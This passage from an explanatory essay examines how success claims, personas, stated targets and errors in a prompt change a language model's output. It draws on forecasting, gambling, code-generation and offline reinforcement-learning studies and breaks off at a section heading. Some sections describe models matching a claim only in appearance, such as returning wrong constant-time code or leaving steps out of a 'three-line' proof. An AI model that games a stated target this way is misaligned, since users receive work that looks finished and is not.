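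Both effects follow from Russo's formula for stand-in labels. The formula combines how sharply a label separates the actions with how well the label correlates with the real goal. A very high threshold can separate the actions sharply and still do harm, because the correlation has become negative.

### Where luck enters language tasks

Choosing a token involves no chance, so luck in a language task has to come from outside the text, as it does in forecasting. Forecasts are commonly graded by the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. For an event with a 60% chance, a forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.24. A forecast of 100% has an expected score of 0.40, which is worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% always gets. But only a forecast of 0% or 100% can score a perfect 0,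 so a model has to be overconfident about uncertain events to match a prompt that says "The forecast below received a perfect score."

Investment advice can go wrong in the same way. Suppose 1,000 people write about their investments. 900 hold a broad fund that gains 7%, and 100 bet on a long shot that pays ten times the stake one time in twenty and otherwise loses everything. About five of them win. A user then prompts a model for the advice of "the trader who made ten times the stake." All five such traders bought the long shot, so a model that conditioned exactly on the description would always recommend it. Someone who followed that advice would lose half the stake on average, since 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. If the model instead imitated all 1,000 people, following its advice would gain about 1% on average. A real assistant has learned a looser association between the description and the long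 shot, and its post-training may lead it to add warnings or recommend a fund anyway.

Multiple-choice questions are a borderline case. The chosen letter fully determines whether the answer is right, so luck doesn't matter if a model can recognize the right letter. Otherwise, the model can only infer what kind of person tends to answer correctly. Suppose 20 people work out a four-option question and are right 90% of the time, while 80 people guess. The first group gives 18 right answers and the guessers give 20. Imitating the people who got the question right would still raise accuracy from 38% to about 56%, but luck limits the gain because more than half of those people guessed.

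Luck can affect the results of agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps, because tools and people can respond unpredictably. Paster and colleagues list conversation among real-world tasks that involve chance. Suppose a task takes ten calls to a website, and each call has a 2% chance of failing without an error message. An agent that checks every result needs 20 steps and almost always succeeds. An agent that never checks needs ten steps and succeeds 82% of the time. A prompt that describes the coming run as having "finished the job in ten steps" fits only the agent that never checks. Similarly, the customers who are satisfied most quickly may be those whose agent asked no questions and happened to guess what they wanted.

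### Naming a method or a record

ESPER's theorem suggests that a prompt should name something the writer controls, such as a method. Knowing that an investor spreads money over many companies doesn't help predict whether a particular company will do well, so a model that imitates such investors copies their choices without assuming they will be lucky.

A long-run record also works, though less perfectly, because luck tends to average out. One long shot in twenty pays off. But someone who puts the same stake on 200 such bets, one after another, comes out ahead only about 0.1% of the time. "Has beaten the market for twenty years" therefore excludes far more gamblers than "made ten times the stake" does. It doesn't exclude all of them. Among a million people who each made 200 of these bets, more than a thousand would be ahead, and if skilled investors were rare enough, the lucky ones could still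 outnumber them. (A claimed record may also be a boast, which is a separate problem.)

When chance affects results, prompts that name a sound method or a long-run record should work better than prompts that name a spectacular result. Naming a method seems safest if the user knows which methods are sound, and naming a record is useful mainly when the user doesn't. If chance plays no part, this reason for avoiding spectacular results doesn't apply. The same reasoning applies to an evaluator who tries many prompts and keeps the one that scores best on a few noisy trials.

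### The nearest experiments

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare these kinds of prompt directly. The closest evidence on targets comes from *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025), which gave six chat models $100 in a simulated investment game. In each round, a model could stop or choose among three gambles. In the version for the two open-weight models, the gambles paid 1.8 times the stake with probability 50%, 3.6 times with probability 25%, or 9 times with probability 10%. Each lost 10% of the stake on average, so stopping immediately was the best choice.

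When prompts told the models to set their own target balance and play toward it, the share of games ending in bankruptcy rose from about 19% to 36%. The models also chose the riskiest gamble more often, 38–42% of the time instead of 26–32%, although it had the same expected loss as the least risky one. Telling the models to maximize their reward, without a target, did not change the bankruptcy rate in this game. The effect of targets ranged from 33 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini to almost nothing for Gemma-2-9B. Many of the GPT models' replies were cut short, so the exact shares of risky choices are unreliable for those models, though the direction of the change is still reliable.

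The direction fits the prediction, but imitation of lucky gamblers is not the only explanation. When every bet loses on average, a player trying to double their money does best with a few large, risky bets, because losses add up over many small ones. A model planning how to reach its target would therefore also take more risk. A slot machine experiment in the same paper gives some reason to doubt the imitation account. Lee and colleagues put a sample game in the prompt, in which the player either bet cautiously or kept raising the stakes. For the three commercial models, the riskier sample clearly increased bankruptcy in only one of six comparisons, though several of the other comparisons had almost no bankruptcies with either sample.

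Information about sound play did help. In the slot-machine game, one instruction said that the game lost money on average and that stopping at once maximized expected value. When the models could choose their stakes, this instruction cut the bankruptcy rate from 82% to 47% for LLaMA-3.1-8B and from 32% to 2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. But it practically gives the answer, so it is stronger help than naming a method.

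Forecasting experiments allow a closer comparison between prompts that claim a strong record and prompts that give a method. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts with four models on 100 questions about events after the models' training data ended. One prompt described the model as a "highly accurate superforecaster," a term for people with outstanding forecasting records. It changed the average Brier score by only −0.001 compared with a bare prompt. Telling the model to start from the historical frequency of similar events improved the score by 0.011, and telling it to imagine 100 similar cases improved it by 0.014. These gains were statistically significant only in a simpler analysis that ignored differences between questions and models.

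This gives the prediction weak support at best, since a claimed track record had no effect and some methods may have helped slightly. Other sound methods made the forecasts worse. For example, prompting models to reason in explicit Bayesian steps worsened the score by 0.030, one of the largest effects in the study. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models may have imitated the form of Bayesian updating without being able to do it properly. A method that helps a skilled forecaster doesn't necessarily help a model that applies it badly.

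None of their prompts claimed a spectacular success, but one rewarded extreme forecasts by offering a $100 tip for a perfect forecast of 0% or 100% and nothing for 50%. With that prompt, the average forecast was 16.0 percentage points away from 50%, up from 13.4, and accuracy did not improve. Most of the other prompts also made forecasts more extreme, so the tip may not have been the cause.

Prompts in actual use often combine a track record with a method, which makes their effects hard to separate. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) includes a prompt that describes a superforecaster with "a strong track record," explains the Brier score and includes an instruction to begin with base rates. A direct test would take a task where chance matters and compare three descriptions of the same length: one of a tenfold gain, one of a twenty-year record and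 one of a method. It would need to average results over many trials, because a prompt that encourages gambling will sometimes produce the best single run.

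## What a claim of success says about its author

A twenty-year record of success claimed in a prompt is weaker evidence of skill than a documented one, because anyone can write the claim. "The solution below passed every test" could come from a competent programmer who ran the tests, an ordinary one who ran two of them, a boaster who ran none, or a novelist writing about a hacker. A model that imitates text continues it as some mixture of these writers would, so whether the claim improves the answer depends on who tends to make it.

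### The limits of flattery

Cleo Nardo gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023), though most of the essay defends a different idea, that training a chatbot to have one trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out. Nardo starts with prompts that contain only a question. Even a perfect imitator of the internet will answer some of these with a misconception, a joke or a piece of fiction.

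A user can do better by first describing the character who will answer, for example as smart, honest and with access to an online encyclopedia. Nardo calls this flattery. It should raise accuracy if and only if characters described that way answer correctly more often in the training text. Modest praise probably meets this condition.

Extravagant praise probably fails to elicit competent behavior. Nardo's example is Jane, who has an IQ of 9000 and a computer of unlimited power. No truthful narrator describes anybody that way, so the text is probably fiction, and fictional geniuses often make stupid mistakes because the plot requires them. A model that continues the text accurately will have Jane invent gadgets, but also make more mistakes than a character who was praised believably.

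The user could add that the story is "100% true and factual." Nardo replies that this sentence is just more text, which the model can treat as false like the rest. Readers trust the blurb on a book's cover because it is outside the story. A prompt has no equivalent, and many invented stories open by insisting that they are true.

Commenters objected to most of these steps. One pointed out that Nardo offers no experiments, and asked for a comparison of plausible praise, absurd praise and a plain question on topics where plain questions do badly. This objection seems right, because Nardo's sample question is about the capital of France, which a capable model will get right with almost any prompt.

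Another reader argued, much as Andreas does, that models imitate authors rather than characters. This view changes the explanation more than the prediction, because absurd praise is still evidence that the author is making things up.

A third objection is that GPT-3 can't play chess like Magnus Carlsen, however much a prompt flatters it. Training gives too little weight to writers whose behavior is hard to reproduce. Praise can therefore point to the right author and still fail, because the model lacks that author's skill. (Requests for superhuman work run into this limit too.)

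Others questioned whether a model can have no trusted text. Developers could put a marker in front of statements they know to be true and train the model on them, though one commenter doubted that the marker would work on harder questions. Nardo's claim is easier to defend for sentences that a user types to a base model than for assistants or for labels that developers train into a model.

### Three kinds of author

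An example with invented numbers shows how much a claim can matter. Suppose 10% of the relevant authors are experts, 80% are ordinary and 10% are boasters, a group that here includes novelists. Experts answer correctly 90% of the time, ordinary authors 60% and boasters 30%. A model that imitates the whole mixture answers correctly 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 60% of the time.

Now the prompt contains a modest claim, such as "I have worked on this for years." Experts make this claim with probability 0.30, ordinary authors with probability 0.05 and boasters with probability 0.20. Multiplying each group's share by its probability gives 0.03, 0.04 and 0.02. Experts now make up a third of the possible authors, up from a tenth. But the share of boasters has also more than doubled, so accuracy rises only to 63%.

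Experts make an extravagant claim with probability 0.001, ordinary authors with probability 0.0005, and boasters with probability 0.05. Given such a claim, the probability that the author is a boaster is 91%, and accuracy falls to 33%. Experts are twice as likely as ordinary authors to make the claim, but this hardly matters because boasters are fifty times as likely as experts to make it.

An added assurance that everything is true is further evidence about the author. Accuracy would return to 60% only if experts and ordinary authors were 50 times as likely as boasters to add it. If boasters are more likely to add it, accuracy falls further, toward 30%.

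Other evidence in the prompt works the same way. Suppose the prompt also contains code with a visible bug, of a kind that appears in 2% of experts' code, 10% of ordinary authors' and 40% of boasters'. (The calculation assumes that, within each group, people who make claims write neither more nor fewer bugs.)

| Prompt | Experts | Ordinary authors | Boasters | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
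| No claim | 10% | 80% | 10% | 60% |
| Modest claim | 33% | 44% | 22% | 63% |
| Extravagant claim | 2% | 7% | 91% | 33% |
| Bug, no claim | 2% | 66% | 33% | 51% |
| Bug and modest claim | 5% | 32% | 63% | 42% |

The same modest claim that raised accuracy by three points in a clean prompt lowers it by nine points when the prompt contains a bug. The bug nearly rules out an expert author, so the claim is now mainly evidence that the author is a boaster rather than an ordinary author, because boasters make it four times as often as ordinary authors do.

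The objection about Carlsen matters here too. If the model gets only 65% right when it imitates an expert, its accuracy is 57.5% without a claim and 55% with the modest claim. The claim still makes both boasters and experts more likely as authors, but the model no longer imitates experts well enough to offset the added boasters.

### Do models infer an author?

All this assumes that models estimate who is writing. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, tested this with Alpaca, an early assistant, on questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from Alpaca's internal state at the end of a question, whether its answer would be truthful. The classifier's F1 score was about 65%, better than guessing but far from reliable. Because Alpaca had not yet started its answer,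 they suggest that the state reflected the question's style or false assumptions.

They then trained Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on others about unrelated facts. The share of truthful answers rose from 32% to 58%, according to human judges. Training on false answers lowered it to 7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary trivia didn't help, so practice at answering questions can't explain the gain. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the model had learned which kind of author to imitate.

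The evidence that truthful training helps is weaker than the evidence that untruthful training harms. Many of the questions contain a false assumption, so a model can raise its score just by learning to answer "no" more often. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error, while untruthful training cut it to 31%.

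In a second experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained a small network on equations by four invented authors. For each of several arithmetic operators, an author used either the true meaning or a false one. In one version, two authors were nearly always truthful and two nearly always untruthful. In the other, each author was truthful about different operators. In the first version, a classifier could predict whether the network would answer truthfully about new operators, but it did worse in the second. A claim of competence can therefore help across many subjects only if the people who make it tend to be reliable across those subjects.

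### Claims against code

Programming is a harder test, because the prompt can contain both a statement about quality and code that contradicts it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes the original experiment and introduced OpenAI's Codex, a GPT model further trained on GitHub code. The researchers wrote subtly wrong solutions to 30 programming problems, with mistakes such as off-by-one errors. They then gave Codex prompts with three solved problems, either all correct or all subtly wrong, followed by a new problem.

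Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap grew with model size. An instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. Larger models were better at matching the quality of the code in the prompt, but *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that they still wrote more correct code overall, even after bugs.

This is fairly good evidence that Codex infers an author, because the bugs were in finished solutions to other problems, so a programmer could ignore them. The researchers considered whether unusual input had confused Codex instead, but thought this unlikely because GitHub contains plenty of code with the same kinds of mistakes.

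In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried many small changes to a single prompt for GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool. Copilot had to finish a function that removes an email address from a database. The risk was SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker slip commands into the database through an input such as the address.

| Change to the prompt | Vulnerable completions |
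| --- | --- |
| None | 6 of 25 |
| Names a well-known programmer as author | 4 of 25 |
| Names the study's lead researcher as author | 11 of 24 |
| Asks for the work to be done "in a secure manner" | 10 of 25 |
| Adds a comment that an injection flaw is fixed | 12 of 25 |
| Rewords the task with the same meaning | 10 of 25 |
| Misspells words throughout the file | 13 of 23 |
| Adds a secure database function | 0 of 18 |
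| Adds a vulnerable database function | 17 of 18 |

The comment about a fixed flaw is close to a success claim, and the researchers expected it to help. Instead, the number of vulnerable completions doubled from 6 to 12, possibly because people write such comments in projects that have had the flaw. But rewording the task alone raised the count to 10, so neither the doubling nor the small drop with the famous author's name is strong evidence of an effect. Pearce and colleagues warn that their samples may be too small for statistical conclusions. Only the two changes that added database code had effects far too large to be noise.

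One result counts against the idea that Copilot estimates how careful the code's author is. The original prompt had a database password written directly into the code, which careful programmers avoid. Replacing it with the recommended method left 8 of 25 completions vulnerable, no better than before. If Copilot had been making such an estimate, the change should have helped at least slightly. Copilot may have been copying the nearest database function instead.

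### Copying, memory and harder problems

In several later experiments, errors in a prompt led models to make more errors, but for reasons that may have little to do with an inferred author. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) changed a small detail in the first half of a function and asked models to finish it. On one set of problems, the success rate fell from 41–55% to about 3% or less. The task is harder whoever the model imitates, because the bug is part of the function and even an expert would have to notice it and work around it.

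Memorization is another explanation. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) used real code with a history of bugs. In one case, a line should have used an object called p2, but the original programmer had typed p1, and GPT-3.5 made the same mistake. Training data often contain both the buggy version and the later correction, so the model may have memorized the buggy one.

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to the Codex experiment. It tested 11 reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. It gave them one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check each solution before writing their own. The problems were ones that strong open-weight models solved only some of the time. On competition mathematics, accuracy typically fell by 10–20 percentage points for the open-weight models.

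The size of the effect varied widely. With one wrong draft on a set of 2024 competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 18%, while GPT-5 went from 89% to 88% and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%. On a 2025 set, GPT-5 fell from 91% to 85%. Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro only on mathematics. On a test of code reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B fell from 89% to 81%, and a 32-billion-parameter Nemotron model fell from 77% to 54%.

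In another condition, the prompt stated clearly that the draft was wrong and warned against copying it, but accuracy still fell substantially on most tasks. The author account does not easily explain this, because someone who correctly marks a draft as wrong is probably careful, and a model that inferred a careful author should do better.

Copying explains it more easily. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24, so researchers can compare the structures of different solutions. The models' new solutions were closer in structure to the wrong draft than solutions they wrote without seeing a draft, even when the prompt said that the draft was wrong. When the models correctly rejected the draft themselves, the Nemotron models recovered most or all of their accuracy, but GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its usual level.

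A context full of errors can thus lower performance because the model infers an incompetent author, copies the errors or faces a harder problem. The experiments can't fully separate these causes, but each is a reason to remove a bad example from a prompt before adding praise.

### When a model's own words mislead it

The errors so far were in the prompt, but a language model also treats each sentence it has written as evidence about what comes next. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls the resulting mistake self-delusion.

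Their simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from a log of the expert's choices and their results, but the log doesn't record what the expert knew. In the log, each box is chosen half the time, and the chosen box always has the prize.

The model then has to choose a box itself. It picks one at random, which is the best it can do, and predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the chance is 50%. The model has learned the log perfectly, but it treats its own guess as evidence of where the prize is, as if the expert had made it.

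*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that can't identify the author of a research paper and outputs a guess, "Maxwell." People who name a paper's author usually know who it is, so the model then continues as if someone who knew had written the name, and the rest of the answer may argue that the guess is right.

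An expert persona could make this worse. Suppose a model finds two names equally likely and picks one at random, so its choice has a 50% chance of being right. An expert would give the right name 90% of the time, and someone guessing would give it 50% of the time. If the prompt suggests an expert rather than a guesser, the model should continue as though the name has a 90% chance of being right instead of 50%. The persona makes the rest of the answer more confident without making the name more likely to be right. This follows from the theory, but none of these experiments tests it.

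Ortega and colleagues point out that asking for success can cause the same mistake. Much as with luck, the model treats the desired result as evidence about hidden facts, even though the user who typed it in hasn't learned any of those facts.

When an answer opens with a confident error, the rest can go wrong in two ways. If the model doesn't detect the error, it builds on the opening as if it were true. If it does detect the error, it may infer that the author is careless and continue carelessly. A success claim at the top of the prompt makes the first problem worse and may be too weak to prevent the second. In the median example, a function that begins by taking the middle element of the sorted list is likely to omit the averaging step that an even-length list needs.

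### Why bad results may not correct it

Ortega and colleagues used a five-armed bandit to test whether a model detects that its guesses keep failing. The best arm paid off 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in their setup knew which arm was best and chose it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. An imitator without this information then played 20 rounds.

Suppose the imitator pulls arm 3 and loses. If it treats the pull as the expert's, it reasons that an expert would be 0.6/0.1 = 6 times as likely to choose arm 3 if that arm were the best than if another given arm were. The loss is only a third as likely (0.25/0.75) if arm 3 is the best. Together, these double the odds on arm 3, so the imitator becomes more confident in an arm that has just lost. In two of the three runs the paper prints, it settled mostly on a wrong arm.

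The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. In causal reasoning, an intervention is a value that someone sets from outside, so it carries no information about the hidden facts that would normally determine it. The imitator then drops the factor of 6 and learns only from the payoff, and a loss counts three to one against the arm. In all three printed runs with this method, the imitator was mostly choosing the best arm by the end. But an ordinary language model processes every token the same way, whoever wrote it, so it has to learn this distinction from suitable training.

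The hidden fact can also be the author's skill. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. If the log comes from random players, two-thirds of the winners started with a heart. An imitator conditioned on a win therefore starts with a heart two-thirds of the time, and it wins two-thirds of its games. It would always win if it started with a diamond, because it would then choose diamonds in the later rounds too. But its chance of starting with a diamond depends on how the random players continued after a diamond, and they usually chose a heart in a later round and lost.

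Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their results removes self-delusion and reduces mistakes like the one in the card game. Post-training often includes something similar, so assistants should be less prone to these mistakes than base models, though the proof is for an idealized procedure.

Measurements on long tasks show that the problem hasn't gone away entirely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) inserted errors into the record of a model's earlier turns and found that the more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Among models that answer without reasoning first, larger ones were no less affected. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy gradually declined when it repeatedly revised its own answers, whereas taking a majority vote among independent answers improved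 accuracy.

But errors don't have to build up like this. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that long answers aren't bound to go wrong, partly because models routinely correct themselves partway through. It also argues that only a small share of tokens are decision points, and that grammar and context largely determine the rest. A wrong opening is dangerous mainly when it settles one of those decisions and nothing later leads the model to reconsider it.

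According to Ortega and colleagues, self-delusion doesn't arise if no hidden factor influenced both the expert's actions and their results. It also becomes negligible if the model's observations reveal enough about the hidden factor, because the model's own guesses then add almost nothing. For language models, they expect the problem to be small when the prompt contains a lot of information about what the writer knew, and large when the prompt is ambiguous and the model can't gather more information.

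Writing the median function requires no private knowledge, so a capable model can be deluded about little except how careful the author is. Answering a question about who wrote an obscure paper requires a fact that the writer knew and the model may lack. Including the paper's first page in the prompt would supply that fact. Running the median function on a list of four numbers would expose a wrong opening. A failed test is much stronger evidence than one lost pull in the bandit, because correct code never fails a correct test.

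## Targets beyond anything in the data

No function can reliably find the median of an unsorted list without reading the whole list. A user can still write "The function below finds the median of any list in constant time," meaning that the running time doesn't grow with the list. A model might ignore the claim and write the usual function, which sorts the list first. Or it might write code that fits the claim by returning the middle element of the unsorted list, which takes constant time but is almost always wrong for a long list.

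Both reactions occur in return-conditioned imitation when the target is higher than any return in the log. Research on that method gives some idea of when to expect each.

### What training leaves open

When no case in the data reached the target, coverage is zero and Bayes' rule is undefined, because it would divide zero by zero. A network still produces an action, because it can process any number. But training has corrected its output only for returns that occur in the log. Two networks could match the log equally well and behave completely differently at a target one point above the highest return in the log. In Rawat's terms, the model has to extrapolate to such a target, and the training objective doesn't constrain what it does.

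According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a target that is too low may make the model imitate mediocre episodes, while one that is too high may take it outside the data. A target near the best return in the log is a compromise, but the log often has the fewest examples there.

### A useful target that almost never occurs

Poor coverage can make the method fail even when the task is deterministic. The bound for nearly deterministic tasks assumes unlimited data, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example in which the method needs an impractically large amount.

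An episode starts with a choice between two branches. On the rich branch, the right action earns 1 point per step, but the behavior policy takes it only 10% of the time. On the poor branch, the right action earns 0.5 points per step, and the policy takes it 50% of the time. After a wrong action on either branch, the agent earns no more points.

The rich branch is better for a player who knows what to do, but most of the modest scores in the log come from the poor branch. Earning 3 points takes six right actions in a row on the poor branch, which happens 1.6% of the time, and three on the rich branch, which happens 0.1% of the time. A model with a target of 3 points therefore chooses the poor branch about 94% of the time.

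A score indicates the rich branch only if the poor branch cannot produce it. In a 20-step task, that means more than 10 points, which at most about one episode in 10 billion earns. In a 40-step task, at most one episode in 10²⁰ earns a high enough score. The number of episodes needed to see such a score grows as 10^(H/2), where H is the number of steps.

A value-based method needs far less data, because it learns from single steps. Once the log contains a few examples of the right action on the rich branch earning a point and allowing the player to continue, the method can add up the points from 20 such steps, even though no episode contained all 20.

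Brandfonbrener and colleagues found the same weakness in neural networks. In their test, a point moves around a plane with a goal region in the center, and the log comes from a random walk that drifts toward the top right. They tried three ways of scoring the walks. The return-conditioned imitators did well when the reward rose gradually as the point got closer to the goal, but they had trouble when only the goal carried a reward. In the third version, called "ring of fire", the point gains 1 inside the goal but loses 1 in a ring around it. The ring is larger than the goal, so a random walk that reaches the goal usually loses more than it gains, and the log has few if any positive returns. The imitators never learned to get a positive score in this version. The same random walk produced the log each time, so the difference came from how often it got a good score.

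Imitators of this kind also have trouble joining the good half of one episode to the good half of another. This matters in a set of maze tasks where a simulated four-legged robot has to combine parts of different routes. In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) report that on two logs from a medium-sized maze, the Decision Transformer scored 4.3 and 1.2, while IQL, a value-based method, scored 71.2 and 70.

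For text, the counterpart would be an answer that combines one author's knowledge with another's care, when the training data contains both but never in the same document. Large language models generalize much more broadly than these small networks, so they may well manage the combination. The maze results only show that imitation with a high target doesn't guarantee it.

### Obeying the target

Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when the target exceeds the best return in the log. They compared the Decision Transformer with RvS, the small, ordinary network that often matches its performance. They trained both on three logs from a simulated walking robot and then raised the target step by step.

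With targets above the best return in the data, RvS's performance depended on the quality of the log. It held up when the log came from a moderately skilled controller, with or without an expert's episodes added. The third log contained everything a controller had done while still learning, so most of its returns were low. With that log, RvS improved as the target rose, peaked when the target was near the best return in the data, and then got much worse. The Decision Transformer's performance stayed roughly level past that point with all three logs.

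Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the Decision Transformer was ignoring targets beyond the data. It receives the return and the situation as separate tokens, and its attention layers, which determine how much each token influences the output, can give the return almost no weight. RvS takes in both as a single input and can't separate them as easily. The researchers tested this by combining the return and the situation into one token at each step of the Decision Transformer. The altered model followed the target closely, and its performance dropped quickly once the target went beyond the data, so the original model's stability came from its ability to ignore the return.

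Their remedy has two parts. The first is to train more often on episodes with high returns, so that the network gets more examples near the targets users will request. Discarding the other episodes would waste most of the data. The second part applies to networks like RvS. During training, the method takes the top 5% of episodes and adds a random amount to their return labels, so that each label is at least as high as the best real return. The network still has to predict the actions in those episodes, so it learns to respond to impossibly high targets with the behavior seen in the best episodes.

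With the expert's return as the target, the remedy raised the average score of RvS by 18% and that of the Decision Transformer by 8%. The largest gain was for RvS on a running task, again trained on the log of a controller that was still learning. The remedy raised its score there from −0.4 to 40.4, on a scale where 0 is random behavior and 100 is an expert. Training more often on good episodes wasn't enough by itself, because performance still fell when the target exceeded the best return in the data.

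A simpler fix would be to cap the target at the best return in the log. But when Nguyen and colleagues tried four targets for RvS on the walking task, the best target was 80% of the log's best return for one log and 100% for the other two, so a user would have to find the right cap by testing. None of these fixes makes the model reliably better than its data, and Nguyen and colleagues describe doing so as an open problem.

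### Ignoring the target

The Decision Transformer is protected by its ability to ignore impossible targets, but it may also ignore targets it could reach. Chen and colleagues found that its scores rose and fell with the target. In later work, however, *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) notes that the model's actual return doesn't match the requested one, and Yang and Zhang found that the model hardly responded to the target at all on the running task.

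Yang and Zhang measured the gap between requested and achieved scores, over targets from the lowest return to the highest. For the Decision Transformer, the gap averaged 21 points on the 100-point scale. Their own method reduced the gap to 9 points. It trains a second network to estimate how much future reward each action will bring, then penalizes the imitator whenever a higher target leads it to an action with a lower estimate.

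They also tested two methods that train the imitator to prefer actions with high estimated value. These methods scored much better than the Decision Transformer when the target was high. But they followed targets worse, with average gaps of 33 and 34 points, since they tend toward their best behavior whatever the user requests.

Post-training may have a similar effect on assistants, which would help explain why the promised comment made almost no difference to the chat model that Luo and colleagues tested.

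### What each failure looks like in a prompt

A claim in a prompt has its own tokens, so a language model can ignore it, as the Decision Transformer ignores a strange return, but the architecture doesn't force it to. In the constant-time example, a model that ignores the claim writes the ordinary function and gets the ordinary score, while a model that follows the claim writes a constant-time function that is incorrect.

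Obeying the prompt is most dangerous when an answer can appear to meet the target without meeting it. Suppose a prompt says that the proof below is complete and only three lines long, but every valid proof takes a page. The easiest way to match the description is to leave out steps. A claim that the answer is "the best ever written" doesn't offer this shortcut, because it doesn't say what the answer looks like. It might make the model's tone grander, or have no effect.

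A tester has to try several targets to distinguish the two failures. If the model ignores the targets, its scores stay flat as the claims get stronger. If it responds to them, its scores should rise while the claims are believable and fall once they aren't. A tester who compares only a bare prompt with an extravagant claim could see a drop and conclude that success claims always hurt, even though a more modest claim would have helped.

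### Asking for a stated score

The best evidence on targets in prompts comes from experiments that state the target as a number. In *Large Language Models to Enhance Bayesian Optimization*, Liu, Astorga and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to tune hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training a machine-learning model, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree. Testing each combination takes a full training run, so the aim is to find good settings in few attempts.

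The LLAMBO system gives GPT-3.5 a description of the problem, the settings tried so far with their scores, and a target score. GPT-3.5 then proposes new settings to reach that target. The scores for the settings already tried come from real tests, so the prompt works like a small log with measured labels.

LLAMBO computes the target as follows:

target = best score − α × (worst score − best score)

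Lower scores are better here, as with error rates, and "best" and "worst" refer to the settings tried so far. The user chooses α. Suppose the error rates so far range from 10% to 30%:

| α | Target error rate | What the prompt asks for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 20% | Halfway between the worst and the best |
| −0.2 | 14% | Good, but short of the record |
| 0 | 10% | Equal to the record |
| 0.01 | 9.8% | Slightly better than the record |

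Liu and colleagues measured each proposal's regret, the gap between its score and the best possible score, as a share of the range from best to worst. As α rose from −0.5 to 0, both the average proposal and the best one improved. Above 0, the average proposal got worse, but the best single proposal came at α = 0.01. As α rose, the proposals also became less varied and less like the settings already tried. At α = −0.2, they covered about the same region as the best fifth of known settings, but at α = 0.01 some fell outside it.

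A target slightly beyond the record therefore seems to make the typical proposal worse, but occasionally to produce one that is better than any from a safer target. This trade-off suits hyperparameter tuning, where a developer can test several proposals and keep the best. Someone who will use the first answer without testing it is better off asking for no more than the record. Liu and colleagues chose the cautious value of −0.2 when they compared LLAMBO with other methods, and LLAMBO produced better proposals than the others.

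The result at 0.01 calls for some caution, because a best single result is noisier than an average and that target is barely beyond the data. The comparison also shows only where to set a target, not whether naming a score works better than asking for good settings.

*Reproducibility Study of: Large Language Model Bayesian Optimization* (Rychert, Spagnolo and Posashkov, 2025) leaves these questions open because it reports no test of different values of α. The study replaced GPT-3.5 with Llama 3.1 70B and confirmed that LLAMBO proposes better settings than the standard alternatives. Two smaller models often returned unusable output, such as proposals with missing settings.

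Lange, Tian and Tang (2024), in *Large Language Models As Evolution Strategies*, asked for a far larger improvement. Their prompt lists groups of earlier solutions to a numerical problem from worst to best, each group with its score. The last line gives a score about twice the best so far, and the language model fills in the solution. The system then tests several variations of that solution and adds the results to the list. Despite the extreme target, the system did better than random search and another simple method on standard test problems and small control tasks.

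The target may not explain much of the success, though. Putting the earlier solutions in random order hurt performance substantially, which suggests that the models were mainly continuing a visible trend. Leaving out the scores made GPT-4 do worse, but Lange and colleagues treat the scores and the request for improvement as one design choice, so the effect of the request alone isn't clear. The system also tests every proposal, so a bad one does little harm.

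A model can also choose its own target. In *Long-Context Language Decision Transformers and Exponential Tilt for Interactive Text Environments*, Gontier, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) trained a language model on text adventure games, whose maximum scores vary widely. Because the right score to request in a new game is unknown, the model first predicts the probability P(g) of each score g from the current situation. It then picks the score with the highest P(g) × exp(αg), where α ≥ 0 and larger values favor high scores more strongly.

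For example, the model might give a 60% chance to a score of 0.3 (as a share of the maximum), almost 40% to 0.6, and 0.01% to a perfect 1. With α = 0, the target is 0.3, the most likely score. With α = 10, the three values are about 12, 161 and 2, so the target is 0.6. The perfect score isn't chosen because its probability is so low. As long as the model's predictions are reasonable, this avoids both mediocre and impossible targets. A user who writes a success claim has to make the same judgment without seeing those probabilities.

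### Who could have written it

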